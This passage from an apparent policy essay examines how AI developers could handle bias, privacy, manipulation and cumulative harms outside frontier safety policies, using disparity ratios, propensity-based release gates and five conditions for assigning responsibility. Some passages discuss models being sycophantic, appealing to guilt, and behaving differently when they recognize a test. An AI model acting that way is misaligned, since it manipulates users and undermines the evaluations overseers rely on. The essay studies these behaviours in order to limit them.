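- Persuasion and manipulation: the model outdoes existing techniques for fraud, or its misinformation causes immediate severe harm.
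- Socioeconomic disruption: AI displaces many workers without adequate support, leaving large groups in poverty.

For long-term checks on discrimination, they suggest comparing the rates at which different groups get a good outcome. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 usually indicates little disparity, but they warn that it means little unless auditors also check combinations of characteristics. For example, a hiring tool might receive equal numbers of applications from four groups and shortlist 10 percent of Black women, 30 percent of Black men, 30 percent of white women and 10 percent of white men. Women and men would each be shortlisted at an overall rate of 20 percent, as would Black and white applicants. The ratios for sex and race would both be 1, even though Black women were shortlisted at a third of the rate of Black men.

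These thresholds measure the harm itself, but some would be crossed too late. By the time large groups are in poverty, a developer can do little about it. Others depend on "acceptable industry standards", which could loosen if every hiring tool became more biased. Privacy has no category of its own, though fraud that relies on stolen personal information falls under persuasion.

The proposal is also mainly for model developers, who rarely know whom an employer hired. A developer could enforce a threshold for discrimination only if its customers agreed to report their results. Raman and colleagues suggest a sensible division of labor for social harms, in which researchers and civil society assess the harm's severity, regulators set the limit, and developers keep their models within it. They cite a survey in which 51 to 78 percent of AI experts wanted outsiders to set such thresholds.

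Some of the proposed thresholds would require stronger safeguards or restrict particular uses rather than halt a model. This answers the objection that frontier policies have the wrong remedies for bias.

### Lower capability levels

A developer could also keep its capability thresholds and add lower ones, as Google has for some risks but not for manipulation. This would suit harms that depend on the model's skill. Suppose a model can name the right street for 30 percent of ordinary holiday photos. A lower threshold could require the developer to test whether the model refuses to locate private individuals, and to look for users who keep searching for the same person, neither of which would delay the model's release for long.

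Lower levels are useless if reaching them triggers no requirements, as OpenAI found with "low" and "medium". Mowshowitz agrees that every decent model would now be at least "medium", but he regrets losing a scale for comparing models. A level can still be useful after every model has reached it if it requires developers to keep doing something, such as testing the safeguards every year.

Raman and colleagues recommend treating small increases in a capability as a reason to investigate further, not as intolerable in themselves. Otherwise, developers would have an incentive not to look for them. This is good advice for persuasion and for finding strangers, but it does not help with bias or with errors such as dropping a date from a claimant's file, which can get better or worse regardless of the model's capabilities.

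### Release gates based on propensity

A release gate based on propensity would hold back a model that behaves badly too often. Parts of this idea already exist. xAI set a limit on how often its models could answer certain dangerous requests, and OpenAI promised to let behavior problems block a launch. Anthropic publicly reports on its models' propensities as part of its work on sabotage. It could report rates of sycophancy and appeals to guilt in the same way, and set a limit for each.

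Testing before release is practical for moderately rare behavior. A developer could be 95 percent confident that a chatbot appeals to guilt in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations if about 3,000 independent test conversations contained no such appeal. But a chatbot with a true rate of 1 in 2,000, half the limit, would pass that test only 22 percent of the time, so the developer would do better to run a larger test and allow a few failures. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, the developer would need at least 300,000 conversations without an appeal, so for very rare behavior it would have to rely more on monitoring after release.

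Blocking every model that exceeds a limit could also do harm. Suppose the current model gives sycophantic replies in 2 percent of conversations about relationships, the new one does so in 1.2 percent, and the limit is 1 percent. Blocking the new model would leave users with the worse one. The developer could instead release the new model with a fixed deadline, such as three months, for getting below the limit. Without a deadline, it could keep releasing models that exceed the limit as long as each one improved slightly on the last.

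The developer would also need to choose test conversations that resemble real use, and to keep checking afterwards, since a model may behave differently when it recognizes a test. Even so, such gates are the best available option for sycophancy and everyday manipulation. They measure the behavior that causes the harm, and the developer can usually change that behavior by retraining the model or editing its system prompt.

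### Five conditions for a defensible division

None of these options requires a single policy for everything. A company can reasonably leave a harm out of its frontier policy if the arrangement that replaces it meets five conditions. They are a new proposal and do not come from any company, law or study:

- Named owner: a particular team, organization or regulator is responsible for the harm.
- Standard: the owner has a written limit, set in advance, that a test can show someone has exceeded.
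- Power to delay: someone can hold back a release, a feature or a particular use until it meets the standard.
- Public reporting: outsiders regularly see the results, including bad ones, in a form they can compare over time.
- Escalation: if the harm grows beyond what the owner can handle, a fixed trigger sends it to the people who run the frontier policy or to a regulator.

OpenAI's sycophantic update shows why a written rule is not enough without a test to enforce it.

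The table applies the conditions to the arrangements in place in December 2026.

| Kind of harm | Named owner | Standard | Power to delay | Public reporting | Escalation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | Yes: mainly employers and other users of AI | Partly: the American four-fifths rule, but few limits from developers | In the EU, from December 2027 | Weak | Rare: NVIDIA requires an ethics committee to review it |
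| Privacy violations | Mostly: whoever holds the data | Partly: legal duties, but no limits for leaks or profiling by models | Partly: European authorities can ban unlawful data processing | Weak | None in most frontier policies |
| Harmful manipulation | Yes for campaigns, less clearly for everyday pressure | Hardly any | Partly: EU bans and OpenAI's promise on behavior | Partly: occasional studies | For large campaigns only |
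| Cumulative harm | No | No | No | Scattered research | No |
| Deployment-context harm | Unclear: the supplier and the user may each rely on the other | Varies by field | The user can refuse the tool; EU duties from December 2027 | Rare | Only for catastrophic harm |

Bias comes closest to meeting the conditions for leaving a harm out. Discrimination law assigns responsibility, and good tests exist. Developers could supply much of what is missing by publishing a limit for paired-application tests and reporting the results for every model. If they did, leaving bias out of a frontier policy would be easy to defend. Silva and Oduro report that NVIDIA's policy escalates unlawful discrimination at scale to an independent AI ethics committee, and other companies could do the same without adding a capability threshold.

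Handling privacy separately from frontier safety policies is reasonable when the problem is a company mishandling data, because regulators already have real powers over that. It is harder to defend when a model becomes good at identifying strangers. This is a capability of the model itself, it may grow with each version, and data protection law may not cover private individuals who use it. A capability level below the dangerous-capability thresholds would suit it well.

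Manipulation needs to be handled in two ways. Organized campaigns belong in a frontier policy or the legal documents that accompany it, where Google and Anthropic already describe levels of ability. A companion app that makes its users feel guilty needs a release threshold based on how often it does so. OpenAI could also return severe persuasion to its policy through its research categories, which it reviews periodically.

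Deployment-context harm mostly belongs outside frontier policies, because a developer cannot test every office. The supplier and the user could assign responsibility in their contract. For example, a benefits office could test a summarizing tool on 500 old files before using it on new ones. If the tool dropped an important date from 1 percent of files, the office would have a better than 99 percent chance of seeing at least one error. The contract could set a maximum error rate and let the office suspend the tool if later checks found a higher one.

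The case for separation fails for cumulative harm, because no other team or agency is responsible for it. Karnofsky may be right that people should notice such harms and react to them, but someone has to watch for them. A government could ask its statistics office to survey the same people every year about their skills, friendships and use of AI, and could require developers to supply usage figures. A regulator would also need to be able to act on the findings, since the harm might come from several companies' products rather than one.
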